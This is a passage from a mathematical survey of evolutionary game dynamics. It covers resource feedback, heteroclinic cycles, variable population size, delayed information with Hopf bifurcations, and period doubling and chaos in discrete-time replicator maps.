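The level n_c rises from 1/2 at x = 0 to 3/4 at x = 1. With n fixed below 1/2, cooperation dominates, and with n fixed above 3/4, defection does. Between these values, the game is a stag hunt with a threshold at x = (2n - 1)/(5 - 6n). As n increases, the threshold enters the interval at x = 0 when n = 1/2 and leaves it at x = 1 when n = 3/4. Both bifurcations are transcritical, though Weitz and colleagues call them saddle-node bifurcations. The pure states exist throughout and only exchange stability with the threshold, as in hawk-dove when C falls to V.

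If n varies slowly and the population starts with a poor resource and few cooperators, cooperators soon take over and the resource begins to recover. Once n passes 1/2, full defection is also stable, but the population stays cooperative because it is on the cooperative side of the threshold. Full cooperation becomes unstable at n = 3/4. By then defectors are so rare that the resource keeps improving for a while even as their share grows. They then take over quickly, and the resource declines. Cooperators cannot spread again until n falls below 1/2, and they also start from a tiny share. The switch comes later the longer one strategy has dominated, because the other has become rarer.

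### Why the paths approach the edges

This delay makes the swings grow, and they never settle into a limit cycle. To prove it, let V(x, n) be a function with the slopes

(3x - 1)/(x(1 - x)(0.5 + 1.5x)) in x, and (n - 2/3)/(εn(1 - n)) in n.

V is lowest at the interior rest point and grows without limit towards the edges of the square. As the population and the resource change, V changes at the rate

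(3x - 1)(n_c(x) - n) + (3x - 1)(n - 2/3) = (3x - 1)(n_c(x) - 2/3).

Since n_c rises with x and equals 2/3 at x = 1/3, the two factors on the right always have the same sign. V therefore never falls, and it stops rising only at moments when x = 1/3. This rules out closed orbits, including limit cycles, just as a falling potential does for a single equation, and every path that starts inside the square, except at the rest point, moves out towards the edges.

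The same argument covers the other cases. When p₁q₀ = p₀q₁, n_c is the same at every x, V is constant, and the orbits are closed. When p₁q₀ < p₀q₁, n_c falls as x rises, V also falls, and the population converges to the interior rest point from any mixed start. Weitz and colleagues give an example with p₀ = 0.95, p₁ = 1.5, q₀ = 1 and q₁ = 3, which leads to x = 1/3 and n = 0.40.

The edges of the square form a heteroclinic cycle, which runs through the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), with x written first. Weitz and colleagues prove that it attracts nearby paths, using a theorem that compares how strongly each corner pulls paths in and pushes them away. The comparison is easy to do by hand. Suppose a path arrives near (0, 0) when the share of cooperators is a small number h. They grow at rate p₀, so they need about ln(1/h)/p₀ units of time to become common. Meanwhile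 n shrinks at rate ε, and by the end it is roughly h^(ε/p₀). The path thus leaves the corner at that distance from the next edge. The other three corners contribute the exponents p₁/(εθ), εθ/q₁ and q₀/ε. Over a full round ε and θ cancel, and h turns into roughly

h^(p₁q₀/(p₀q₁)).

In the example the exponent is 3, so a strategy that drops to 1 percent in one round drops to about one in a million in the next, and to 10^(-18) in the one after that. Each round takes about three times as long as the one before. Because ε cancels, the resource's speed affects the timing but not the outcome.

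No real population can follow such a path for long. Lin and Weitz (2019), in *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, simulated 10,000 individuals, and one strategy eventually disappeared. If the defectors disappear first, the cooperators restore the resource permanently. Otherwise, the resource runs down permanently. In the symmetric case, where the equations predict closed orbits, chance also carried simulated populations to the edge of the state space.

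The outcome also depends on which individual the offspring replaces. In each event of their simulations, a random individual plays a random opponent and reproduces at a rate equal to its payoff. If the offspring replaces a random third individual, the large-population limit is the replicator equation. If it replaces the opponent, x can change only when a cooperator plays a defector, so the payoffs between two cooperators or two defectors have no effect. In the asymmetric example, a cooperator earns 1 against a defector at every n, while a defector earns between 2 and 4.5 against a cooperator. Under this rule, both cooperators and the resource would die out, with no oscillation.

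Mutation that adds μ(1/2 - x) to x' instead eliminates the heteroclinic cycle, because neither strategy can become arbitrarily rare. In the asymmetric example, the interior rest point remains unstable as long as μ is below 1/27, whatever the value of ε. The edges now repel paths because the population becomes mostly cooperative where the resource is nearly depleted, which raises n, and mostly defecting where it is nearly full, which lowers n. Since paths can settle neither at the edges nor at the rest point, the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem for two-variable systems guarantees at least one limit cycle. A small amount of random experimentation therefore replaces the ever slower and wider swings with regular oscillations.

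### When cooperation does not always pay on a poor resource

Weitz and colleagues also examine cases where cooperating is not always the better choice on a depleted resource, still assuming that defection dominates when the resource is full. If defection dominates on a depleted resource too, cooperators vanish and the resource stays depleted. The outcome is the same if the game on a depleted resource is a stag hunt. A population that starts with many cooperators restores the resource, which makes defecting attractive. Defectors then deplete the resource again, and by then cooperators are too rare to spread.

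If a depleted resource creates a hawk-dove game, cooperators persist, but there may be too few of them to restore the resource. In one example from Weitz and colleagues, with θ = 0.2, the resource recovers only if more than 83 percent of the population cooperates, but the game on the depleted resource settles at 75 percent, so the resource stays depleted. When they raise a cooperator's payoff against a defector from 4 to 9, the game would settle at 89 percent if the resource stayed depleted. The resource therefore recovers to n = 0.21, and the share of cooperators settles at 83 percent. In this model the population can avoid ruin only if p₀ is positive, meaning that the first to cooperate gains by it.

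In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback in a Network with Two Communities*, Betz, Fu and Masuda (2024) give each of two communities its own resource and add a shared one that depends on interactions between them. If the communities are alike, a local resource that is neither full nor depleted holds steady only at x = 1/(1 + θ). The same condition applies to the shared resource, but with its own value of θ. If the two values differ, no x satisfies both conditions, so at any steady state at least one kind of resource is completely full or completely depleted. In one example, the local resources hold steady when 1/9 of the members cooperate, and the shared one when 1/6 do. The population settles at 1/9, with the local resources at 81 percent of their maximum and the shared one at zero.

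### Resources that recover or decay on their own

In the model of Weitz and colleagues, n keeps rising or falling until x changes. Fish stocks and pollutants behave differently, because for any given behaviour they tend towards some level. Tilman and colleagues build this into the equations. Suppose a pollutant decays at rate k, and x is the share of people who emit little. Let n = 0 stand for the pollution level that results if everybody emits a lot and n = 1 for the level if everybody emits little. Then

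n' = k(x - n),

so the environment follows behaviour with a lag. At the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) the environment now changes, so they are no longer rest points, and the heteroclinic cycle around the square is gone.

Limit cycles can take its place. When both gains from leading are positive, neither pure state is stable. Tilman and colleagues find cycles in this case if the gains from following have the larger product, as before, and the environment responds slowly enough. With the payoffs of the asymmetric example, the interior rest point is at x = n = 0.73 and is unstable if k is below 0.031. Just below that value, a small limit cycle surrounds the rest point (a Hopf bifurcation), and each cycle takes about 67 units of time.

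Cycles require a slow environment. If k is large, n stays close to x, and the system reduces to the single equation x' = x(1 - x)D(x, x), which cannot cycle. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, the environment's speed does not affect whether cycles occur, because n is not drawn toward x.

If one of the two gains from leading is negative, one pure state is stable. A limit cycle can then also exist, and the starting state determines whether the population oscillates or ends up using a single strategy.

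In the supplement to their article, Tilman and colleagues apply the framework to fishing. If fishers sell at a fixed price, the profit from extra effort depends on the stock but not on what other fishers do. Leading is then as profitable as following, the two products are equal, and no cycles occur. Cycles are also absent in a version where the price falls as the total catch grows. But if low-effort fishers catch more per unit of effort when there are many of them, perhaps because they tell each other where the fish are, following is more profitable than leading, and simulations show a stable limit cycle. So for this kind of system to oscillate, the resource must respond to its users, and people must also gain from doing what others already do.

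### Population size as the second variable

Population size can take the place of the resource. Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006) introduced such a model in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, and Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008) analysed it in detail in *Ecological public goods games*. Individuals form groups of up to eight, with each place empty with probability z, the fraction of vacant space. Cooperators contribute 1 to a common pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among the S members present. A cooperator gets back r/S of its own contribution, so contributing raises its payoff in groups smaller than r and lowers it in larger ones. An individual who is alone does not play.

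In a dense population the groups are large, and defectors spread. As they spread the payoffs shrink, births fall and the population thins out. Groups then become small enough for cooperators to gain, and the population recovers. With x as the share of cooperators, the equation is

x' = -z x(1 - x)F(z), where F(z) = 1 + (r - 1)z⁷ - (r/8)(1 - z⁸)/(1 - z).

F is the average of 1 - r/S over all groups with at least two members. It does not contain x at all, so density alone decides whether cooperators gain or lose. Density in turn depends on x:

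z' = (1 - z)[δ - z(1 + x(r - 1)(1 - z⁷))].

Here δ is the death rate, and the baseline birth rate, which individuals have without any payoff, is 1. For δ = 1.2, defectors on their own die out, and the outcome depends on r:

| Multiplication factor r | What happens |
|---|---|
| below 2.08 | no mixed rest point; extinction |
| 2.08 to 2.37 | mixed rest point, but unstable; extinction, apart from possible limit cycles close to 2.37 |
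| 2.37 to 6.53 | cooperators and defectors coexist |
| above 6.53 | cooperators take over |

The mixed rest point appears and disappears in transcritical bifurcations, in which it passes through the state with only cooperators. It becomes stable in a Hopf bifurcation at r = 2.37. At that point, only about 15 percent of the space is occupied, an average group has two members, and 44 percent of the population cooperates. Even in the last two rows, a population that starts too sparse or with too many defectors dies out, since cooperators need partners. With a death rate of 0.8, defectors can survive without cooperators, so the population never dies out. Hauert and colleagues prove that the mixed rest point is then stable whenever it exists, so the population does not cycle.

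Limit cycles occur only in a tiny range of r, which Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli overlooked at first and added in a correction. In one of their cases the Hopf bifurcation is at r = 2.767, and at r = 2.76 cooperators and defectors oscillate indefinitely. As r falls further, the oscillations quickly grow until the population dies out. With groups of up to twelve, they also found a stable mixture surrounded by an unstable limit cycle, which is surrounded by a stable one. Small disturbances to the mixture therefore die away, while larger ones start a lasting oscillation. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, report both limit cycles and heteroclinic cycles when population density can change. They also find that high mortality can help cooperators invade, but only if cooperators meet each other more often than they would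 by chance.

### When changing numbers cannot cause cycles

A variable population size does not always add a second variable in any useful sense. Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015), in *Stochastic game dynamics under demographic fluctuations*, let payoffs determine who survives competition. When two individuals compete, each one's risk of dying is inversely proportional to its payoff in that encounter. Let g be the growth rate both types have without competition, and let K set the scale of the population. With the payoffs a, b, c and d of the usual matrix, a large population follows

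N_A' = N_A[g - (N_A/a + N_B/b)/K] and N_B' = N_B[g - (N_A/c + N_B/d)/K],

which ecologists know as the competitive Lotka-Volterra equations. With N for the total, the share of A-users obeys

x' = x(1 - x)(N/K)[(1/c - 1/a)x + (1/d - 1/b)(1 - x)].

The total N changes how fast x moves but never its direction, so x cannot cycle. The bracket has the same pattern of signs as in the ordinary game, so dominance, coexistence and stag hunt games each keep their type, but the rest point moves. For a = 1, b = 0.75, c = 1.25 and d = 0.5, the replicator equation leads to an even split, while this model leads to a share of 10/13, or 77 percent, A-users.

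The shift can be much larger. In the snowdrift game, a relative of hawk-dove, two people stuck behind a snowdrift both benefit if either shovels. Huang and colleagues set the benefit at 1.5, the cost at 1, which two cooperators share, and the payoff when nobody shovels at 0.05. The replicator equation predicts 47 percent cooperators. Their model predicts 964 cooperators and 18 defectors, because defectors who compete with each other hardly ever survive. Chance is likely to eliminate so few defectors, after which the population returns to about 1,000 cooperators.

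Chance also eventually eliminates the whole population, because its size is not fixed. Huang and colleagues find that the expected time until then grows rapidly with population size, so the deterministic equations still describe large populations well. They reject the alternative of letting payoffs raise birth rates. It would give the replicator equation multiplied by N, but a population with only one type would either die out or grow without bound.

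### Mates and crowds when density is free

Kuperman's results on mate finding and crowding assumed that some outside process keeps the total density constant, so a death rate m that both types share cancels out of x'. When density can change, mortality matters, and Kuperman finds that a type on its own can die out below a threshold density because its members seldom find mates. A rare newcomer at constant density only has to earn more than the residents, but when density can change, its payoff against them must exceed m, because it finds no mates and has no other source of births.

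In the prisoner's dilemma, a rare defector earns more than the cooperators around it, but defectors still die out if that payoff is below m. Full cooperation can then be stable if cooperators can sustain themselves. In the regulated population at full density, it was never stable.

Kuperman works out the free-density case in detail only for rock-paper-scissors, where the three pure states form a heteroclinic cycle. Suppose a win has payoff w and a loss has payoff -l. At constant density, passing each corner raises a path's small distance from the edge to the power l/w, so the cycle attracts paths only if l exceeds w. At free density the power is (l + m)/(w - m), so the cycle attracts paths even when w exceeds l, as long as the difference is less than 2m. For w = 1.05, l = 0.95 and m = 0.1, the power is 1.11 per corner and 1.35 per round. In a simulation with these numbers, a population that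 started near an even mixture settled there, while one that started near a pure state followed the heteroclinic cycle. On that path, the density of the rarest type fell below 10^(-50) within about a thousand units of time, which would mean extinction in any real population.

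## Delayed information and the onset of oscillation

Most of the cycles so far needed a second variable beside x, such as another population, a resource or a density. Old information can produce cycles without one. Suppose people meet and copy one another as before, but the average payoffs they compare are a time τ old. (τ no longer stands for the length of a step.) Then

x'(t) = x(t)(1 - x(t)) D(x(t - τ)).

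The factor x(1 - x) has no delay because it reflects whom people meet now. Tao and Wang analysed this equation in 1997, and Alboszta and Miękisz (2004), in *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, interpreted it this way, as imitation. *Deterministic Approximation of a Stochastic Imitation Dynamics with Memory* argues that assuming instant payoffs is reasonable for viruses, which do not calculate their fitness, but not for individuals who decide how to change their strategy.

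### Why a delay counts as memory

With delayed information, the velocity of a population at x = 0.5 depends on its past. If its share of A-users was 0.2 a time τ ago, it moves at 0.25 × D(0.2), and if the share was 0.8, it moves at 0.25 × D(0.8). Predicting what happens next requires the whole record of x over the last τ units of time. Mittal, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Delayed Replicator-Mutator Equation*, therefore describe the state as effectively infinite-dimensional. The proof that x cannot return to an earlier value assumed one velocity for each value of x, so it no longer applies.

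The proof with the potential V also fails, because V now changes at the rate -x(1 - x) × D(x(t)) × D(x(t - τ)), which is positive whenever the present and delayed advantages have opposite signs.

In the hawk-dove game with D = 1 - 3x, the share of hawks overshoots each time it crosses one third. When the share is rising, people go on copying hawks after the crossing because their information dates from when hawks were scarce and did well. The share starts to fall exactly τ units of time after the crossing, when people receive information from the moment of the crossing. By then the share is above one third, and it can overshoot in the same way as it falls.

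### The critical delay

Whether these overshoots shrink or grow depends on the delay and on how strongly the population reacts. Let x* be a stable mixture, and let λ = -x*(1 - x*)D'(x*) be the rate at which small deviations shrink without a delay, where D' is the slope of D. Write x = x* + u with u small. Since D is zero at x*, changes in the factor x(1 - x) have no effect to first order, and

u'(t) = -λ u(t - τ).

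Try u = e^(st), where s may be a complex number. Its real part is the rate of growth and its imaginary part the speed of oscillation. Substituting gives the characteristic equation

s = -λ e^(-sτ).

At the border between shrinking and growing, s is purely imaginary, s = iω. Separating the real and imaginary parts leaves

cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = λ sin(ωτ).

The smallest positive solution is ωτ = π/2, so that ω = λ. The mixture therefore loses stability when

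λτ = π/2,

and the oscillation that starts there has period 2π/λ = 4τ. The period makes sense because in a regular oscillation x falls fastest a quarter of a period after its peak. For that to be the moment when the news of the peak arrives, the news must be a quarter of a period old.

In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin (2026) also checks that the real part of s increases as τ passes the critical value, and that no other root reaches the stability boundary at the same time.

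For hawk-dove with V = 2 and C = 6, λ is 2/3. The critical delay is 2.36, where oscillations start with a period of 9.4. According to the formula of Mittal and colleagues, small deviations eventually die away without oscillating if λτ is at most 1/e, which here means a delay of up to 0.55. For delays between 0.55 and 2.36, the share of hawks oscillates around one third with shrinking amplitude. At τ = 2.5, small oscillations double in amplitude in about 41 units of time, or roughly four cycles.

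The stability of the equilibrium depends only on the product λτ, so it stays stable under longer delays when the population learns more slowly. Proportional imitation divides the speed of learning by Δ, which is 3 in this game, and so raises the critical delay to 7.1.

The result also holds for curved D, because it depends only on the slope of D at x*. In Itkin's model, people gain by breaking a rule, but an institution punishes them with a probability that depends on how common rule-breaking was a time τ ago. Suppose the gain is 1, punishment lowers the payoff by 2, and the probability of punishment is 1/(1 + e^(-k(x - 1/2))). At the mixture, half the population then breaks the rule, λ is k/8, and the critical delay is 4π/k. An institution that reacts more sharply (larger k) restores the mixture faster if it acts without delay, but raising k from 10 to 40 lowers the critical delay from 1.26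 to 0.31.

### The cycle that appears

The change at λτ = π/2 is a Hopf bifurcation, in which a rest point loses stability through oscillation and a cycle appears around it. If the bifurcation is supercritical, the cycle is stable and grows from zero size as the parameter passes its critical value. If it is subcritical, an unstable cycle exists before the critical value, and past that value the population immediately moves far from the rest point.

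The linear equation cannot tell the two apart, since it allows swings to grow without limit. Ben-Khalifa, El-Azouzi and Hayel (2017), in *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays*, include the nonlinear terms and find that the bifurcation is supercritical for every two-player game with a stable mixture. Itkin proves the same for the whole family of S-shaped punishment responses. The size of the cycle grows as the square root of the excess delay. For hawk-dove, the formula of Ben-Khalifa and colleagues gives

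amplitude ≈ 0.55 √(τ - 2.36),

so the share of hawks swings by about 0.12 on either side of one third at τ = 2.4 and by about 0.21 at τ = 2.5. The formula is accurate only near the critical delay.

For long delays, the oscillation is easier to follow in the log-odds of hawks, which rise by 1 per unit of time while the delayed hawk share is near 0 and fall by 2 per unit while it is near 1. Each cycle then lasts about 4.5τ, with hawks making up nearly the whole population for 1.5τ and almost none of it for 3τ. At τ = 10, the hawk share drops to a few in a billion, so a real population would lose its hawks.

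The average share of hawks over a cycle is still one third, for the same reason as in the loops of two populations. The average payoff in the population is 1 - 3x², so oscillation lowers its average over a cycle by three times the variance of x, from 2/3 at the steady mixture to close to zero when the delay is long.

### When not everybody's information is equally old

So far everyone's information had the same age. Ben-Khalifa and colleagues let the delay vary at random from one individual to another. D then depends on an average over past values of x, which smooths out the peaks. Their formulas give these critical values for hawk-dove:

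| Age of the information | Mean age at which the mixture loses stability |
|---|---|
| the same for everybody | 2.36 |
| anything from 0 to a maximum, equally likely | 3.70 |
| gamma distribution with shape 3 | 4.0 |
| gamma distribution with shape 2 | 6.0 |
| exponential distribution | never |
| current for 20 percent, equally old for the rest | 2.8 |
| current for 40 percent, equally old for the rest | 4.6 |
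| current for at least half | never |

The gamma distribution has a long right tail and becomes narrower relative to its mean as its shape number rises. At shape 1 it is the exponential distribution, which gives the newest information the most weight, and the average n of past values follows n' = k(x - n), where 1/k is the mean delay. This is the pollution equation of Tilman and colleagues, with an advantage that depends only on n. Leading then earns exactly the same payoff as following, so no cycle appears at any k.

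The last row follows from a more general condition. If the advantage depends partly on the present x and partly on its value a time τ ago, a delay can destabilise a stable mixture only if the old value has the stronger effect. Wesson, Rand and Rand, who proved in 2016 that delays cause Hopf bifurcations in two-strategy games, considered a case of this kind, in which a delay affects some meetings and not others. In hawk-dove, suppose only the payoffs from meetings between a hawk and a dove arrive late. Then small deviations obey

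u'(t) = -(2/9)[u(t) + 2u(t - τ)],

and the mixture loses stability at a delay of 5.4. If only the payoffs from meetings between two hawks or two doves arrive late, the factor 2 moves to the current term, and the mixture is stable at any delay.

*Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) applies the idea to games whose payoffs change with the share of cooperators. People meet the present population, but the payoffs depend on the share of cooperators a time τ earlier. The delay does not move the rest points, and a Hopf bifurcation again occurs at a critical delay.

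People may also use old information on purpose, because a longer record is more reliable. *Delayed response in the Hawk Dove game* (Burridge, Mao and Gao, 2017) studies players who optimise their play against a finite memory of past encounters. The mixture also becomes unstable here at a critical memory length. A longer memory is an advantage while play is stable, but once play oscillates, players with shorter memories do better.

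### Late offspring

In animal populations, the more obvious delay is the time offspring take to grow up. Alboszta and Miękisz call this delay "biological" and a delay in information "social", and they show that the two have opposite effects on a mixture of the two strategies.

Suppose adults die at rate 1 and offspring join the adults a time τ after their parents played. Then

N_A'(t) = -N_A(t) + f_A(t - τ)N_A(t - τ),

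and likewise for B. Let h be the share of A-users among the offspring now joining, which equals x f_A/F at time t - τ, with F the average fitness. The share of A-users among the adults changes as

x' = (arrivals per adult) × (h - x).

So x always moves towards h and stops if it gets there, whereas under delayed information nothing in the present state slows the movement until the information changes. The value of h also lies between the old share and x*. In hawk-dove, add 2 to every payoff, because numbers of offspring cannot be negative. If 60 percent of the population are hawks, then 50 percent of the offspring are hawks. If only 30 percent of the adults are hawks when these offspring mature, the share of hawks rises past x*, which is one third, but cannot pass 50 percent. Each swing is therefore smaller than the one before, and the mixture is stable at any delay. In the game where a player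 earns 1 for meeting the other strategy and 0 otherwise, h is always one half, so x approaches one half without overshooting.

This changes when one strategy's offspring take longer to mature than the other's. *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* (Miękisz and Bodnar, 2021) shows that the rest points then move. In a snowdrift game, for example, two cooperators might earn 4 each, a cooperator 3 and a defector 5 when they meet, and two defectors nothing. Without delays, 75 percent cooperate at the stable rest point. A population of cooperators whose offspring mature at once grows at rate 4 - 1 = 3. If a rare defector's offspring mature after a delay τ, the population has meanwhile grown by a factor e^(3τ), so the defector's payoff of 5 is effectively only 5e^(-3τ). This is below the cooperators' 4 if τ exceeds ln(5/4)/3, or about 0.074, and then everybody ends up cooperating.

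In a stag hunt, the strategy with the longer delay has a smaller basin of attraction. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators can take over from some starting states if their offspring mature faster than defectors' offspring. Two later papers, *Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics* (2024) and *Intrinsic noise in structured replicator dynamics modelling time delays* (2024), model offspring as waiting in a separate "kindergarten" for each strategy. In these models, the strategy with the longer delay again has a smaller basin.

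### Which games can oscillate

All these oscillations occur around a mixture. The delay does not affect the stability of a pure state. Near x = 0, for example, the delayed equation reduces to u' = D(0)u, which does not contain the delay, because old information about a population that has long been almost uniform is still correct. In the prisoner's dilemma, D is negative at every x, so defection has the higher fitness at any past state and the share of cooperators always falls. In a stag hunt, both pure states stay stable and the threshold between them stays unstable, but which pure state the population reaches now depends on its recent past as well as on the present share of stag hunters.

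Without mutation, then, a delay that is the same for both strategies produces cycles only in games like hawk-dove and snowdrift, and only if it affects information. Mittal and colleagues added two kinds of mutation, adults who switch at random and offspring who fail to inherit their parent's strategy, and searched one example of each type of game for stable limit cycles:

| Game | Cycles under delayed information | Cycles under delayed offspring |
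|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | if the delay affects both strategies, or only defectors | none found |
| Stag hunt | if the delay affects only defectors | if the delay affects both |
| Prisoner's dilemma | none found | if the delay affects both |
| Cooperation dominates | none found | if the delay affects only cooperators |

Mutation opposes oscillation in the snowdrift game because it pulls the population towards an even split according to its current state. In an example with λ = 0.5, the critical delay is 3.1 without mutation. The critical delay rises to 4.3 if adults switch strategy at a rate of 0.1 in each direction, and at rates of 0.25 or more no delay destabilises the mixture.

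In the stag hunt, a delay can destabilise a mixture only after mutation, or random switching between strategies, has made the mixture stable. With payoffs that put the threshold at one half, switching at a rate of 0.3 turns the threshold into a stable mixture. A delay of 4.6 in the defectors' fitness then makes this mixture unstable again, with oscillations.

Delayed offspring produce cycles only under much stranger conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma studied by Mittal and colleagues, the population cycles when only 7 percent of offspring inherit their parent's strategy and the delay is 20. Most offspring of defectors are then cooperators, and most offspring of cooperators are defectors, so each generation tends to reverse the make-up of the one before. Nearly all of the cooperation in this cycle comes from offspring that did not inherit their parent's strategy, though Mittal and colleagues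 present the cycle as a way for cooperation to persist.

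## Discrete time steps, periodic orbits and chaos

When information is delayed, people keep switching to a strategy after it has stopped being the better choice. This also happens without a delay if everyone switches at once, because nobody can react to the others' switches until the next round. Periodical cicadas, annual plants and pink salmon reproduce in non-overlapping generations, and many farmers choose their crops once a year. In such populations x changes in jumps, so the replicator equation's smooth curve is at best an approximation.

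Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three rules for getting from one value of x to the next. In their game, an A-user earns p on meeting a B-user, a B-user earns 1 - p on meeting an A-user, and players with the same strategy earn nothing, so each strategy does better when it is rarer. Then f_A = p(1 - x), f_B = (1 - p)x and D(x) = p - x, so under the replicator equation every mixed population converges to x = p. If the two gains add up to G instead of 1, the results below hold with the step multiplied by G.

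### Three maps with one limit

Let δ now be the length of a step. In the reproduction map, each individual leaves 1 + δ × fitness successors, and with F as the average fitness,

next x = x(1 + δf_A)/(1 + δF).

In the imitation map, people copy at a rate proportional to the payoff gap, as in proportional imitation, but the gap keeps its initial value for the whole step:

next x = x + δx(1 - x)D.

Exponential weights is a learning rule from computer science. Each strategy has a score, which rises by δ times its payoff at every step, and people choose a strategy with probability proportional to e^score. This gives

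next x = x e^(δf_A)/(x e^(δf_A) + (1 - x)e^(δf_B)).

All three rules tend to the replicator equation as δ goes to zero. In one step, x changes by δx(1 - x)D/(1 + δF) under reproduction and by δx(1 - x)D under imitation. Dividing by δ and taking the limit gives x(1 - x)D in both cases. Exponential weights raise the log-odds of A by exactly δD per step, a rate of D, which is also the rate at which the log-odds grow under the replicator equation. People who learn by exponential weights therefore follow the replicator equation exactly, except that they look at D only once per step.

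The next table shows where each map takes a population in a single step from x = 0.2 if p = 0.45.

| Step δ | Reproduction | Imitation | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2039 | 0.2040 | 0.2040 |
| 1 | 0.234 | 0.240 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.600 | 0.753 |

At the largest step, the reproduction map stops short of 0.45 and the other two overshoot it.

The reproduction map cannot overshoot p in this game. It multiplies the odds of A, x/(1 - x), by (1 + δf_A)/(1 + δf_B), which tends to f_A/f_B as δ grows. Multiplying the odds by f_A/f_B gives p/(1 - p), so even an infinitely long step would only take the population to p. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that the map converges to p from every mixed start, whatever the step size. Pandit, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2017), in *Weight of fitness deviation governs strict physical chaos in replicator dynamics*, show that it also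 converges to a rest point in every symmetric two-player game with two strategies and non-negative payoffs. In these games A's share at the next step increases with its current share, which rules out cycles.

### Overshooting and period doubling

Close to p, imitation and exponential weights do the same thing to a small deviation. Each step multiplies it by

1 - δp(1 - p).

For p = 0.45, p(1 - p) is 0.2475. If the step δ is below 1/0.2475 = 4.04, the factor is positive and the population approaches p from one side. Between 4.04 and 8.08, the factor is negative but greater than -1, so the population lands on the other side of p each time, closer than before. Above 2/0.2475 = 8.08, it lands farther away each time, and p is unstable. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that under both maps every mixed start leads to p if δ is at most 2/(p(1 - p)).

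Just past that value, the population settles into a two-step cycle. Under the imitation map with p = 0.45 and δ = 9, the share of A alternates between 29 and 59 percent. As δ increases further, each of these two values becomes unstable in the same way that p did. The share still returns close to each value every second step, but it now lands alternately above and below it, so the cycle takes four steps instead of two. This second doubling occurs at a δ of about 10.5. At δ = 11, the share of A cycles through 27, 66, 14 and 55 percent. Further doublings, to eight, sixteen and more steps, follow after ever smaller increases in δ.

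The step in the imitation map cannot exceed the smaller of 4/p² and 4/(1 - p)², because beyond that more people would leave a strategy than were using it. For p = 0.45, the limit is 13.2. If p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, the step reaches this limit before p loses stability, so the population converges at every permitted step.

That range depends on A-users and B-users reacting equally strongly to a payoff gap. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, let the two groups' reaction strengths differ. For every game that rewards the rarer choice, wherever its equilibrium mixture lies, they find a pair of reaction strengths that makes the population chaotic at large steps. They also construct rules that produce chaos without imitation, in which people compare their payoff directly with what the other strategy would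 earn.

### Chaos

With p = 0.45 and δ = 13, two populations that start at 30.0 and 30.1 percent stay close together for several steps of the imitation map, moving through 71, 1 and 9 percent. After ten steps, one is at 74 percent and the other at 26.

Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke defined this kind of behaviour in 1975. In their sense, a map is chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two come arbitrarily close together and then separate again, infinitely often. Populations that start from two such points can look identical for a long time, but they never settle down together.

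The definition is hard to check directly, but a map of an interval that has a cycle of length three is always chaotic in this sense, and also has cycles of every other length. Such a cycle exists whenever some path rises on its first step and is below its starting point after its third. The path from 30 percent does this, going to 71, then 1, then 9. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos detect cycles of length three at steps of about 12.5 for p = 0.45, and prove that the imitation map is chaotic at large enough permitted steps if p lies between about 0.444 and 0.556.

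Exponential weights have no upper limit on the step, and Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show that a large enough step produces chaos for every p except 1/2. At p = 1/2, where the two gains are equal, the population instead alternates between two shares that add up to 1, from all but countably many starting points. For p = 0.45, chaos requires a large step. The second period doubling is near δ = 25, and cycles of length three appear only around δ = 55.5. The swings are still larger than under imitation. At δ = 9, the population alternates between 19 and 71 percent.

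The average of those two shares is exactly 45 percent, for the same reason as in the loops of two populations. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) builds on this fact, which holds even under chaos because the log-odds stay within bounds. The long-run average share is therefore the same for a chaotic population as for one at rest. Oscillation does lower the average payoff, as it did under delayed information. At δ = 9 the payoff drops from 0.2475 to 0.181. The imitation map does not preserve the average share, which is 43.8 percent in that map's cycle at δ = 9.

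Chaos in Li and Yorke's sense may also be invisible to an observer, because a randomly chosen starting point can have probability zero of lying in the uncountable set. Bielawski and colleagues use an earlier result on the exponential-weights map, that if p is a fraction k/n in lowest terms, then at very large steps a stable cycle of length n attracts almost every starting point. With p = 1/3, an observer would see nearly everybody use A in one step out of three, although the map is chaotic by Li and Yorke's definition. Between the doublings and these very large steps, many kinds of behaviour are possible. At p = 0.3868 and δ = 26, some starting points lead to a cycle of length four and others to one of length six. Near p = 0.375 and δ = 31, Bielawski and colleagues find strong numerical evidence of chaos that an observer would notice, in which typical paths wander over whole ranges of x but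 visit each part of them with a predictable frequency.

Their example is traffic on two roads whose travel costs rise in proportion to the number of drivers. The step is N × ln(1/(1 - ε)), where N is the amount of traffic and ε is the drivers' learning rate. With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.45, the steady flow of traffic breaks down when N exceeds about 800. More traffic can cause this even if drivers learn no faster.

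### Familiar games with large payoffs

Changing the payoffs can have the same effect as changing the time step. Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, fix δ at 1 in the imitation map and vary the game. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns S and the defector earns T. In the range most studies of these games consider, with T from 0 to 2 and S from -1 to 1, they find only rest points, the same ones as in continuous time. Outside that range they find period doublings and chaos.

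The earlier test explains why. If both S and T - 1 are positive, cooperators do better when rare and so do defectors, and the stable mixture gives way to a cycle of length two when

S(T - 1)/(S + T - 1) = 2.

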